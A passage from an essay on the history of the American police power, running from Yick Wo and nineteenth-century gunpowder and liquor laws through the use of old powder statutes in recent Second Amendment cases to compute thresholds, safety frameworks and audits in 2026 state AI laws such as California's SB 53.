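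Yick Wo had come to California in 1861 and had run a laundry in the same building for 22 years. In 1884 the fire wardens inspected it and certified that his stoves and irons did not endanger the neighbours. The health officer approved his drains. In July 1885 the supervisors refused their consent anyway. A police court fined him $10, and he went to jail for not paying.

The city admitted the figures that decided the case. The supervisors had refused petitions from Yick Wo and 200 other Chinese owners, and had granted every petition from non-Chinese owners except Mary Meagles's. Police had arrested more than 150 Chinese owners, while about eighty other laundries in wooden buildings were left alone.

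Justice Stanley Matthews, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, found that the orders gave the supervisors a "naked and arbitrary power" over people as well as places. An official who licensed taverns had to judge whether the applicant was fit to run one, but a supervisor could refuse permission for a laundry for no reason. Matthews did not need to decide whether this power alone made the orders void, because the city had enforced them so unequally that the enforcement violated the Fourteenth Amendment. The amendment protected any person in the state, including Yick Wo, who was a subject of the Emperor of China.

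The city stated that the eighty laundries had no scaffolds on their roofs, and the 1880 orders restricted scaffolds too. If the Chinese laundries had them, that might have been a reason to treat them differently. But the fire wardens had passed Yick Wo's building, and Matthews wrote that nobody had shown any reason for the refusals. The supervisors could have been judging fire risk only if all 201 Chinese laundries were dangerous and all but one of the others were safe.

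The orders also failed as fire prevention. Lorenzo Sawyer, the federal judge who heard a companion case, noted that they covered an area about ten miles by fifteen, much of it farmland and empty sand. He saw no more need to regulate laundries in three-quarters of it than in open country. He added that a properly guarded laundry fire was no more dangerous than a kitchen stove, which anyone could light in a wooden house. Sawyer thought the orders were unconstitutional, but he followed California's highest court, which had upheld them, and left the prisoner in jail.

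The certificates in *Barbier* dealt better with the same danger of fire. An owner whose stove failed inspection could repair it and apply again. Yick Wo already had a fire certificate, so the supervisors' veto could add little to safety, and there was no repair he could make to win their approval.

### A warrant for liquor

Massachusetts passed a liquor law in 1852 that applied to everybody but gave owners almost no chance to defend themselves. If three voters swore that they believed somebody was keeping liquor for sale in a particular place, a magistrate had to issue a search warrant. The officer seized all the liquor he found. He summoned the owner to appear "forthwith" or, if he didn't know who the owner was, posted a notice in a public place for two weeks. The magistrate had to order the liquor destroyed unless the owner proved that he kept it lawfully.

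When Josiah Herrick did not appear, the magistrate found him guilty, ordered his gin, brandy, rum, wine and 107 small bottles of porter destroyed, and fined him $20 plus $25.32 in costs. Herrick went to jail. Another owner, Theodore Fisher, sued the constable who had searched his house.

Shaw ruled for the owners in the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Theodore Fisher vs. Patrick McGirr & others* (1854), three years after he had upheld the harbour line in *Alger*. He did not retreat from *Alger*. A state could forbid people to keep dangerous goods and could seize and destroy them without paying, and his example was gunpowder in a warehouse, where it might kill the firemen who came to put out a fire. But it had to use a fair procedure, and this one had several defects:

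- The warrant did not have to name anybody, or limit the search to liquor that was for sale. A few suspicious bottles on a ship could cost other people the whole cargo.
- An owner who was ill or travelling might not hear of the case until the liquor was gone.
- The three voters never had to repeat their story in front of the owner.
- The state did not have to prove anything. Keeping liquor was illegal only if the owner meant to sell it, and the law presumed that he did.

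Shaw considered the last defect decisive. He also held that the warrant was void because no valid law authorized it, so Fisher could recover damages from the constable. The ruling gave officers a strong reason to care whether a law was constitutional, although it was hard on a constable who had only obeyed a magistrate.

Forty years later, *Lawton* let an officer destroy nets without a prior hearing. The two decisions conflict less than they first appear to, because a net in the water was plainly there to catch fish, while a bottle's appearance didn't show whether its owner meant to sell it. The nets were also cheap, while the liquor law set no limit on the value of what a magistrate could destroy. Brown said that a customs officer could not simply destroy a smuggler's ship. He added that a fisherman who had broken no law could sue for the value of his nets, and the officer would then have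 to prove that the seizure was justified.

A quantity limit on gunpowder was closer to the net law in this respect, because an officer with scales could establish the offence on the spot. But a large stock of powder was worth much more than a net, so Brown's reasoning would favour a hearing before anyone destroyed it, unless the building was already on fire.

A state could also recover more easily when a court struck down a law for its procedure than when the court rejected its purpose. Massachusetts could try again with a fairer procedure, but a better trial for Jacobs would not have saved New York's cigar law.

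### Two treatises on the boundary

Lawyers wanted a rule for predicting which laws courts would uphold. Christopher Tiedeman, a law professor at the University of Missouri, proposed a strict one in an 1886 book that he later expanded as *A Treatise on State and Federal Control of Persons and Property*. Tiedeman (1900) confined the police power to enforcing *sic utere tuo*. Government could stop people from injuring others, and he called any law that went further a "governmental usurpation". He wrote openly that he feared "the absolutism of a democratic majority" because he saw socialists and other reformers gaining votes.

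The rule was less strict in practice than in the preface. Tiedeman admitted that judges could strike down an unjust law only if it violated a clause in a constitution, although he wanted them to read the general clauses broadly against the state. His definition of the police power also allowed restrictions necessary for "the public welfare and the general security", so a legislature could defend many laws that prevented no particular injury. Still, he reported that courts had quoted his book with approval in hundreds of cases by 1900.

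Ernst Freund of the University of Chicago took the opposite approach in *The Police Power* (1904). The encyclopedia entry *Freund, Ernst (1864–1932)* says he defined the power as serving the public welfare by limiting how people use their freedom and property. He regarded it "not as a fixed quantity" but as changing with social, economic and political conditions, and he praised its elasticity. The entry calls his book the first systematic account of the subject, which is a little unfair to Tiedeman, who had published eighteen years earlier.

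Freund's approach suits new dangers better, because nobody writing about gunpowder in 1788 could have listed dynamite. But it gives an owner less to rely on, since the limits of the police power change with conditions and may change again after he has built his factory. Tiedeman's approach gives the owner more certainty in principle, but it leaves open how likely an injury must be before the state can act. The judges in *Sands* had divided on that question when considering the Brooklyn powder magazine.

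Neither Tiedeman's narrow definition of the police power nor Freund's broad one would have helped Yick Wo, because both allowed a state to prevent fires as a way of stopping people from injuring their neighbours. Both men were mainly asking what subjects a state could regulate, and everyone agreed that San Francisco could regulate fire safety.

### The power, the discretion and the vote

The laundry abuses are therefore hard to blame on the breadth of the police power, because any government that can prevent fires can write an ordinance about laundries. A broad power does make pretexts easier, since a legislature that may promote welfare in general can find a respectable reason for almost anything. The uses accepted in *Lawton* include destroying falling houses and slaughtering diseased cattle, but also restraining beggars and vagrants, who were easy to dislike but hard to show to be dangerous.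 But the supervisors could justify their ordinance as fire prevention without relying on the more doubtful uses.

The supervisors could grant exceptions without following any standard, and this was a more direct cause of the abuse. If the orders had required brick or stone in every case, the supervisors would have had to close not only the Chinese laundries but also some eighty with non-Chinese owners, who could have complained and voted against them. The power to grant exceptions removed that restraint, because the city could threaten the whole trade and then excuse the owners it liked.

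But clear standards alone would not have been enough. Fifteen years later, San Francisco's plague rules openly targeted Chinese residents and gave officials little discretion. A night-work ban enforced against everybody could also hurt the Chinese most. The people who bore the burden of all these measures had no say in them. Federal law barred Chinese immigrants from becoming citizens, so Yick Wo still could not vote after 24 years in California.

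Missouri's cattle ban also fits this explanation, since it fell mainly on outsiders. Other failures fit it less well. The net fishermen of Lake Ontario could presumably vote, but if Meyer is right, they lost to richer people with more influence in the legislature. The liquor sellers of Massachusetts could vote too, and their legislature still let a magistrate fine an absent man without evidence. A right to a hearing therefore matters even to people who have a voice in making the law.

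Tiedeman had feared that majorities would use the police power against people with property. Majorities did burden owners such as Peter Mugler, the Kansas brewer, but the cruellest enforcement fell on small businesses whose owners had almost no political influence. Rodriguez traces the limits on the power partly to distrust of factions (groups that use government for their own ends) and partly to the belief that government exists to protect liberty and property. San Francisco's supervisors gave grounds for both concerns by serving one part of the city's population and threatening a trade in which Chinese owners had invested at least $200,000.

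On this evidence, the lack of a vote best explains why the supervisors singled out the Chinese, and unguided discretion let them do it without hurting anyone else. The courts could correct the discretion more easily than the lack of a vote. Even so, the Supreme Court's decision came six years after the first order, and Yick Wo won on unusually stark figures that the city did not dispute. If the supervisors had granted thirty or forty of the Chinese petitions, they could have said that they were judging each building on its merits, and he would have had to prove that they were lying.

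## Whether the power rested on preventing harm or promoting welfare

Christopher Tiedeman and Ernst Freund both accepted fire laws but disagreed about laws that protected nobody from injury, and lawyers and historians still disagree about such laws. On the narrow reading of the police power, a state may only enforce each person's duty not to injure others. On the broad reading, it may promote the general welfare, and private rights extend only as far as that aim allows.

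Richard Epstein, a law professor, is the best-known advocate today of reading the police power narrowly. In *Takings* (1985) he argued that a government has no more authority over an owner than the citizens it acts for have. Neighbours may stop an owner from injuring them, so the state may do that for them without paying. If it demands more, it owes the owner compensation, in money or in a benefit of equal value, such as the same restriction on the owner's neighbours.

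Rodriguez (2024), in *Spheres of Regulatory Governance*, takes a broad view of the power, arguing that state constitutions require governments to promote the people's welfare rather than merely allowing them to.

### Testing the readings on four laws

A limit on gunpowder can be justified as preventing harm or as promoting welfare. A large stock near houses may kill the neighbours, so someone who thinks the police power covered only the prevention of harm can accept New York's limit of 28 pounds. But they must count a risk as a harm, because the limit also bound shopkeepers whose powder never exploded.

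The Boston harbour line is harder to justify on the narrow reading, since everyone agreed that Cyrus Alger's wharf obstructed nobody. Epstein's exception might cover the line, because each owner gained something when the others stopped at it. Shaw's argument for a definite boundary could also justify it, because he was making an existing duty enforceable, not promoting the general welfare. But a narrow reader who accepts Shaw's argument concedes that a state may punish harmless acts to catch harmful ones.

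Mississippi chartered a lottery company for twenty-five years in 1867, but a new state constitution soon banned lotteries. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban in *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880). Chief Justice Morrison Waite conceded that lotteries were not, in the legal sense, wrong in themselves, but he considered them a form of gambling that upset a well-ordered community. People who buy tickets in an honest draw choose to risk their own money. A power limited to preventing harm could therefore justify punishing a rigged lottery, but only a power to promote welfare explains a ban on all lotteries.

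Theatre licences could serve both purposes. A fire at a Brooklyn theatre in 1876 killed nearly 300 people, and a licence requiring wide exits would have fitted the narrow reading, which limited the power to preventing harm. England's Theatres Act 1843 went further by letting the Lord Chamberlain, a royal official, forbid any play if he thought this necessary for good manners, decorum or the public peace. Forbidding a play to protect decorum does not count as preventing injury, though forbidding one to keep the peace might.

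American governments regulated many trades for similar reasons. Scheiber's *Private Rights and Public Power* quotes the historian William Letwin on businesses that people distrusted for their association with "usury, betting, intoxication, or excessive jubilation". Only the broad reading, that the power promotes welfare, explains regulating a business for its association with jubilation. But the narrow reading, that the power prevents harm, covers gunpowder, explosives works, infected ships and most fire limits, so a modern writer can cite those laws as precedents for restraining a dangerous activity without accepting that a state may close a lottery.

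Harm can also be defined so broadly that the narrow reading restricts very little. Rodriguez proposes new *sic utere* principles under which a harm may be in the future or even speculative, and need not fall on anyone a court could identify. His examples include climate change and deep learning in artificial intelligence. He also cites Covid-19, where patients usually could not prove who had infected them, so lawsuits for damages mostly failed and general rules were more useful.

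Under the old law, limits on storing gunpowder already applied before any explosion and protected whoever happened to be passing. The harms from AI are more speculative, since legislators in 1788 knew that gunpowder exploded and roughly what it did to a house. Rodriguez recognizes this problem but finds no obvious solution. He discusses the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should regulate a plausible risk without waiting for proof. He reports Cass Sunstein's criticism that weak versions of the principle are truisms, and accepts that strong versions can block innovation. Without some measure of likelihood, such as the "probable danger" that Judge Livingston required in the Brooklyn powder case, a state could describe nearly any welfare law as harm prevention.

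### Novak's well-regulated society

Novak (1996), in *The People's Welfare*, made the fullest historical case for the broad reading. He read more than a thousand court cases and the century's leading legal and political texts, and traced regulation across public safety, the economy, public property, morality and public health. He argued that the early United States was a "well-regulated society" rather than the laissez-faire country of political legend, and that bylaws, licences, inspections and nuisance prosecutions reached into most parts of economic and social life.

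Novak made one claim about how much regulation there was and another about how judges thought of it. On the second, he wrote that "Private rights were relative; public rights were absolute." His evidence includes the gunpowder laws and the great New York fire of 1835, when the city destroyed buildings to make a firebreak. The owners were paid for the buildings but not for their contents, because the legislature had chosen to cover only the buildings. Novak took this to show that an owner's loss created no right to compensation when public safety was at stake.

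A Boston case that Scheiber cites goes further than any safety law. In *Callender v. Marsh* (1823), the city had lowered a street, which exposed the foundations of a house and cut off its entrance. The Massachusetts court gave the owner nothing, and reasoned that anyone who buys a lot on a hill should foresee such changes. The house had injured nobody, so *sic utere tuo* can't explain the result. (Epstein would say that the city should have paid.)

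In Novak's account, this legal order broke down after the Civil War, though he saw an early sign of the change in 1856, when New York's highest court struck down a liquor law for violating property rights. His essay *Law and the Social Control of American Capitalism* (2010) describes a shift between 1877 and 1932 from local self-government under the common law to a central regulatory state. Citizens gained stronger constitutional rights during the same years, and Novak regards the two changes as closely connected.

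In this later work, Novak answers the natural objection that courts after the Civil War plainly protected business against regulation. He accepts that new rights appeared but denies that they left the state weak. The later work also limits what his first book can prove. If Americans discarded the old tradition, its cases show only what judges once accepted, and anyone who relies on them today has to explain why they should still count.

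### How much of it happened?

Harry Scheiber reviewed the book in 1997. He had spent thirty years arguing that nineteenth-century courts recognised strong public rights, so he welcomed much of the book, but he doubted that regulation dominated American life.

Scheiber's first doubt was about enforcement. Novak argued that each of his cases involved a rule that somebody had enforced, and that the cases showed only a small part of the enforcement that took place. Scheiber replied that most of the population was also missing from those cases. Nearly eight in ten workers were in agriculture in 1820, and 63 per cent still were in 1840. In years of work on canal records, he had found farmers and millers complaining about tolls and routes but almost never about rules for their daily business. The public also refused to pay taxes above two to four per cent of national income, which left few inspectors.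 Another historian, Lawrence Friedman, thought that many schemes for inspecting goods in the western states "probably never lived except on paper".

Scheiber has the stronger argument. A thousand cases from the 1790s to 1877 come to about a dozen a year for the whole country. The true number was certainly higher, because Novak did not try to collect every case and most prosecutions never reach an appeal court, but nobody knows how much higher. The cases are good evidence of legal doctrine, since they show that judges upheld such rules when somebody challenged them, but they are poor evidence of how often inspectors visited shopkeepers. The British reports on gunpowder and the early steamboat inspections suggest that a strict law could go unenforced for decades.

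Strong public feeling about health could exist alongside weak government. In 1844 Ohio built a reservoir in Mercer County for a canal. Residents feared disease and demanded that the state clear the trees from the land it was going to flood. The legislature ordered the canal officials to do it, but the officials ignored the order. A crowd then broke the banks and drained the reservoir, and a grand jury refused to charge anyone.

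Scheiber's second doubt was about enterprise. The legal historian Willard Hurst had argued that American lawmakers mostly wanted to increase production, and used the law to free people's energy for it. Scheiber found that the same courts both restricted property and promoted enterprise. Shaw's court in Massachusetts, which upheld the harbour line, also held that a worker could not sue an employer for an injury caused by a fellow worker's carelessness, reasoning that the worker had agreed to the risk and been paid for it.

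Courts differed on whether mill owners had to let fish pass their dams. Massachusetts judges held that the owners had always owed the public a passage for fish. In *People v. Platt* (1819), a New York court ruled that because the Saranac River had never been navigable, the state could not make owners remove their dams for the sake of salmon without paying them. In the Carolinas, small farmers who fished for food campaigned against dams and large commercial fisheries. The legislature adopted a few mild rules that treated everyone alike, and the commercial fisheries then exhausted the stock.

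Scheiber concluded that judges worked with several principles at once, none of them absolute: public rights, established property rights and economic growth. This fits the decisions better than Novak's formula does. Judges who thought public rights absolute would not have struck down the Massachusetts liquor procedure or the New York cigar law, though Novak could fairly reply that the cigar case came after 1877.

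### People the welfare did not include

Masur (2017) raised a more serious difficulty in *The People's Welfare, Police Powers, and the Rights of Free People*. She admires Novak's book but notes that he kept race and slavery at its margins. Authorities used the power that let them remove gunpowder to remove people as well. They could make paupers, prostitutes, vagrants, gamblers, drunks and even jugglers post a bond for good behaviour. They could also arrest such people for what they were rather than for anything they had done, and punish them without a lawyer or a jury.

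Free black Americans lived under similar rules. Many places, including states of the old Northwest where slavery was illegal, required them to register with a county official and carry a pass when they travelled. South Carolina and other slave states required free black sailors to stay in jail or on board ship while in port. Officials treated the sailors as a kind of infection and borrowed the law of quarantine to justify holding them. Opponents argued that the state was arresting people only for their colour, but they made little progress before the Civil War.

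Masur says these laws were racist but does not attribute them to racism alone. She traces them to English poor laws and to a widely shared belief that a community could choose its members and impose special burdens on outsiders. In her account, the reformers who fought slavery needed individual rights and a stronger central government, and Novak "softly laments" the arrival of both.

Rodriguez quotes Novak's later statement that early states and localities were in the "constant habit" of using their police powers to discriminate. Rodriguez concludes that the people's welfare meant the welfare of those who counted, and that white men made nearly all the decisions about it.

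This history counts against a broad police power without enforceable rights, but it doesn't support the narrow reading either. South Carolina claimed to be preventing danger, as San Francisco later did with its laundries. A rule that lets the state act only against danger gives no protection if officials may declare a group dangerous without evidence. The sailors needed a court that would demand evidence and refuse to accept their colour as a substitute.

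### Was the tradition liberal?

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrain an adult only to prevent harm to others, a liberal test that sounds like Tiedeman's rule. He then asked separately how far the authorities may go to prevent crimes and accidents. He accepted that they may act in advance, but thought governments could abuse this power much more easily than the power to punish, because almost any freedom makes some offence easier to commit.

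Mill used poisons as his example. He thought a government could ban poison if people bought it only to commit murder, but they also buy it for useful purposes, so a ban would burden every buyer to stop a few. He accepted a compulsory warning label, since no buyer could want not to know what was in the bottle. He rejected requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, which would make poison expensive for everyone and impossible for some people to get. He preferred a register in which the seller would record the time of sale, the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. If the buyer had no prescription, a third person might have to be present. Parliament had already required something close to this for arsenic in 1851.

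Most of the safety laws pass Mill's test. The case for a limit is stronger for gunpowder than for poison, because gunpowder can kill neighbours without anyone intending it, and a register would not have prevented the lightning strike on the Nashville magazine. People could also comply with a powder limit cheaply by using the public store. The bans on making and selling alcohol fail the test, and Mill attacked the American ones in the same book. He thought the law had to tolerate gambling but could not easily decide whether anyone should be free to run a gambling house, so a lottery falls somewhere near his boundary.

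Americans of the founding period had a different idea of liberty. Cornell quotes the legal scholar Jud Campbell, who argues that people kept their natural rights when they formed a government, but that the community could restrict those rights for a just cause and with its own consent. The community consented through elected legislatures. One Independence Day orator of the 1790s defined true liberty as "an equal voice in the formation and execution of the laws", rather than the absence of government.

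On this view, a powder law did not reduce anyone's liberty if the people's representatives had passed it for a good reason. The same could be true of a ban on lotteries. Mill would have disagreed, because he feared majorities as much as kings and did not think a vote could justify restraining someone who harmed nobody. Some early American lawyers would also have disagreed. In 1829 Justice Joseph Story wrote that a free government had to hold personal liberty and private property sacred, and could not leave property to the unrestrained will of a legislature.

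The tradition was liberal in Mill's sense when it prevented real injuries through rules that people had the means to obey. In the founders' sense, which rested on consent, it was liberal only for those with a say in making the laws. That excluded women, nearly all free black Americans and, a century after independence, Yick Wo. This exclusion is a worse failure than falling short of Mill's standard, because those who relied on consent had no other safeguard to offer the people they left out.

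### Old powder laws in new gun cases

This history began to matter in practice for American judges in June 2022, when the Supreme Court decided *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*. Lower courts had been weighing the benefits of a gun law against its burden on the right to bear arms. The Court told them to compare the law with old laws instead. The rule concerns only the Second Amendment, so a city does not need to find a similar eighteenth-century law before it bans a brickyard.

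The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wolford v. Lopez* (2026) sets out the method. A judge first asks whether the law restricts people in keeping or carrying arms. If it does, the government has to show that the law fits the historical understanding of the right, usually by citing old laws that are similar but need not be identical. The judge asks how many places had such laws, how widely people accepted them, and whether they and the new law burden the right in similar ways and for similar reasons.

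Limits on gunpowder are an obvious precedent to cite, because many towns had them and courts upheld them. Suppose a city cites New York's 28-pound limit to defend a cap on how many cartridges a gun's magazine may hold. In general terms the laws are similar, since both restrict the amount of a dangerous thing so that one event kills fewer people, but their specific reasons differ because New York feared accidental fires and the modern city fears mass shootings.

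The burdens differ as well. A musket shot took very roughly 100 to 150 grains of powder, and a pound is 7,000 grains, so a householder under a 28-pound limit could still keep enough for at least 1,300 shots. Justice Scalia made a similar point in *Heller*, saying that such fire-safety laws burdened self-defence far less than a ban on handguns. But New Haven allowed only one pound without a licence, enough for about 50 to 70 shots, so the strength of the comparison depends on the town.

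A federal appeals court faced this argument in 2024, in a challenge to the District of Columbia's ten-round limit on magazines. According to the list of contents in Hall Approved's *An opinion was released in case 23-7061, Andrew Hanson v. DC*, the opinion has about one page on powder storage and about seven on old restrictions on weapons "particularly capable of unprecedented lethality". The judges left the limit in force, relying mainly on the weapons restrictions.

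Other old safety laws are closer matches. Clark (2024), in *"Proven" Safety Regulations*, describes a Massachusetts law of 1805 that required inspectors to test-fire muskets and pistols before sale, then stamp the barrels with their initials and the year. The legislature said it wanted to keep unsafe guns from endangering citizens' lives. Clark, a lawyer for a gun-control organisation, uses the law to defend modern handgun safety standards and serial number requirements. The argument for the standards is persuasive because the test and the reason for it are nearly the same. Serial numbers are a weaker match because, although the stamp helped to trace guns, the legislature's stated concern was preventing burst barrels rather than tracing criminals' guns.

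### How general should the comparison be?

In June 2026 the Supreme Court rejected two sets of historical analogues within a week. The first case, *United States v. Hemani*, concerned a regular marijuana user charged under a federal law that bars unlawful drug users from having guns. Dixon's *Case Summary* (2026) explains that the government relied on old laws about habitual drunkards, which the Court found too different in purpose and operation. According to FOX 4's *Supreme Court strikes down federal gun ban for unlawful drug users*, the old laws aimed to make idle people work or to stop drunkards from ruining themselves financially. They also required a hearing or a conviction before anyone lost a liberty, while the modern ban applied automatically. The New Republic notes that this was the first federal law the Court had struck down under the new test.

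A week later, in *Wolford*, the Court voted six to three to strike down a Hawaii law that made it a crime to carry a gun into a shop or any other private property without the owner's express permission. Hawaii had cited colonial laws, the earliest from Pennsylvania in 1721, that banned carrying guns on other people's land without permission. Justice Samuel Alito, for the majority, answered that those were anti-poaching laws that applied to farms and fields where there was game and hardly affected anyone's ability to defend themselves in daily life.

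Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with the result but thought "poaching" described the old laws too narrowly, because nobody could then apply them to any modern problem. She also rejected Hawaii's description, a general power to protect owners' consent, as too broad. She settled on a principle between them, that a state may make focused rules for particular places where people are prone to misuse guns. Hawaii's law failed that test because it covered nearly all private property and responded only to the general danger of guns. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, quoted the same Pennsylvania preamble as Barrett but concluded that the old and new laws both dealt with the harm that armed people can do on someone else's land.

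Barrett and Kagan disagreed less about the history than about how generally to describe it, and the 1721 law cannot settle that question. Barrett's middle level of generality is the most useful, because it requires a specific danger in a specific place and still lets a legislature respond to new dangers. Limits on gunpowder would easily meet that requirement. But she chose that level by judgement, and *Bruen* was supposed to end balancing by judges. Alito acknowledged that the method requires judgement, though he thought it more disciplined than weighing interests.

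Lower courts have had trouble applying *Bruen*. *Unreason by Analogy* (2025) describes judges struggling to decide what counts as an analogue with so little guidance from the Supreme Court. One federal judge, quoted by Clark, complained that his court was "not a trained historian". Jacobi and Conley find contradictory results and compare *Bruen* to a 1976 decision that protected "traditional government functions" of the states from federal control. Lower courts could not make that test work either, and the Supreme Court abandoned it within a decade.

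Hawaii also cited an 1865 Louisiana law that resembled its own more closely than the poaching laws did. Louisiana had passed it to disarm newly freed black people, and the majority gave it no weight, partly for that reason. Masur's work suggests that the problem extends beyond this statute, because many police laws of the period treated some group as a threat. A lawyer who cites them as precedents therefore has to ask whom each one targeted.

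Scheiber's doubts about enforcement also apply to the Court's test, which counts an old restriction as accepted if it was open, widespread and unchallenged. People have little reason to challenge a law that nobody enforces, so the lack of court challenges may mean either that they agreed with the law or that they ignored it.

Missing laws are even harder to interpret. *The Myth of Continuity in American Gun Culture* points out that *Bruen* can make the absence of old regulation decisive. The Duke Center for Firearms Law's *SCOTUS Gun Watch 7/27/2026* reported that the Court had agreed to decide whether the Constitution protects AR-15s and similar semi-automatic rifles, which did not exist when the Second or the Fourteenth Amendment was adopted. New York's legislators limited gunpowder in 1788 because it was a danger in a city of wooden houses. A court cannot infer from the lack of a law on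 semi-automatic rifles whether those legislators thought they had the power to pass one.

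## Which of the old tools AI law now uses

Lawmakers and state attorneys general now use several nineteenth-century legal tools on artificial intelligence, whether or not they have the old statutes in mind. Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Like parts of the Explosives Act 1875, these laws require companies to write down their safety rules and report accidents. Florida and California have also sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for public nuisance, the charge that the Sands brothers faced in 1806. No American law in force in December 2026 requires a licence to train a frontier model or forbids training one.

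### A line at 10^26 operations

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later rounds of training. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large" frontier developer and has more duties.

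New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the accounting firm KPMG. The governor of Illinois signed a third law, SB 315, in July 2026. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three laws as an apparently coordinated set with shared scope, definitions and core obligations.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
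| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Signed 6 July 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $3 million |

Engineers estimate the computation needed to train a language model by multiplying six by the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters) and by the number of pieces of text (tokens) in its training. Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the line. With 34 trillion tokens, the same model would be just over it. The company can do this calculation before training starts, so it knows whether the law will apply. Shaw wanted the same certainty for wharf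 owners when he defended a definite harbour line.

The threshold of 10^26 operations came from an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million to train, and it would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because it did not cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, returned the next year with SB 53, which dealt with transparency and whistleblower protection (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, would also have barred some releases, but later amendments removed that rule.

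A shopkeeper who kept more than New York City's limit of 28 pounds of gunpowder broke the law, while a developer that passes the compute threshold of 10^26 operations only takes on more duties. The threshold is closer to the British rule of 1875 that made people register before they sold gunpowder, so that officials would know where it was.

The revenue threshold has no clear counterpart in the powder laws, which did not depend on a merchant's earnings. It spares small companies the cost of compliance, a concern Captain Nolan raised about the Explosives Bill. But a new company with rich investors and no customers could train a very dangerous model. SB 53 would still require it to report incidents but not to publish a safety framework, and that law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

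### Models below the line

In December 2026, Anthropic published evidence that the threshold misses some of the most capable systems. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code and solve problems. SB 53 also counts that stage, so the figure can be compared with its threshold.

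Despite the disclosure, Anthropic could still be a frontier developer under SB 53. One model over the compute threshold is enough to qualify a company, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN that "most" allows for the company's largest models using more. But the duty to publish a report before release depends on the individual model. A new frontier model requires one, while a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations does not, however capable it is.

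A pound of gunpowder of a given quality had about the same force every year, but the same amount of computing produces a more capable model as training methods improve. Suppose these improvements cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. A model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train in the first year would take 10^26 in the second and about 3.3 × 10^25 in the third. A law with a fixed computing threshold could therefore cover the first model and miss an equally capable one two years later.

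backslashN worries more about international agreements. Some proposals would let researchers publish better training methods because inspectors would be watching every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models need fewer than 10^26 operations, smaller clusters that nobody is watching may soon be enough.

The states could lower the threshold to 10^25. It would still be definite and would cover more models, many of them harmless, but it would go out of date in the same way. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027, though only the legislature can change them. British ministers had more freedom under the Explosives Act of 1875, because they could extend it by order to newly discovered dangerous substances.

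Another option is to measure the model instead of the computation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that each company adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. People often express it as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of about 2.08 gives a perplexity of 8, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

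A limit on loss would keep up with improved pretraining methods, since loss measures their result. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in response and calls loss an excellent research tool, but he sees drawbacks in using it to set a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so two models with equal loss could differ greatly in their ability to break into computers. Loss is also harder to check than computation, because the result depends on which text the company uses for the test.

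The 1875 Act avoided some of this trouble by defining an explosive by the effect it was made to produce. SB 53 also defines a catastrophic risk by its effects, as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But the duties to manage that risk apply only to models above the compute threshold.

### Safety plans that nobody approves

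Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it protects its models from theft. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this approach and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

An explosives manufacturer also drafted its own safety terms, but it needed the Home Secretary's approval before it could open. In California, no official approves a framework before the company trains or releases a model. The less a company promises, the fewer promises it can break, so the law gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague. Publication partly offsets this, since customers, journalists and rival companies can see whose promises are weakest.

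The penalties add only modest pressure. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which a developer counts as large, and a much smaller share of the market leaders' revenue. A vendor's summary, Carahsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, puts the Illinois maximum at $3 million.

Illinois added a yearly independent audit. The auditor confirms that a company is complying with its own standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). New York had passed a similar requirement but dropped it after months of negotiation heavily influenced by the industry. Most of the technology lobby fought the Illinois bill, though Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the opposition. Companies that already had their own standards perhaps had less to lose from an audit, much as careful explosives makers had stood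 to gain from rules that bound their rivals.

An auditor who only checks whether a company keeps its promises can do nothing about a promise that is too weak. The explosives inspectors could enforce the rules and also act on dangers that no rule covered.

The federal government has obtained auditors by agreement. On 29 September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Donald Trump. (The administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?*, November 2026.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a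 month after that deadline, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards are settled.

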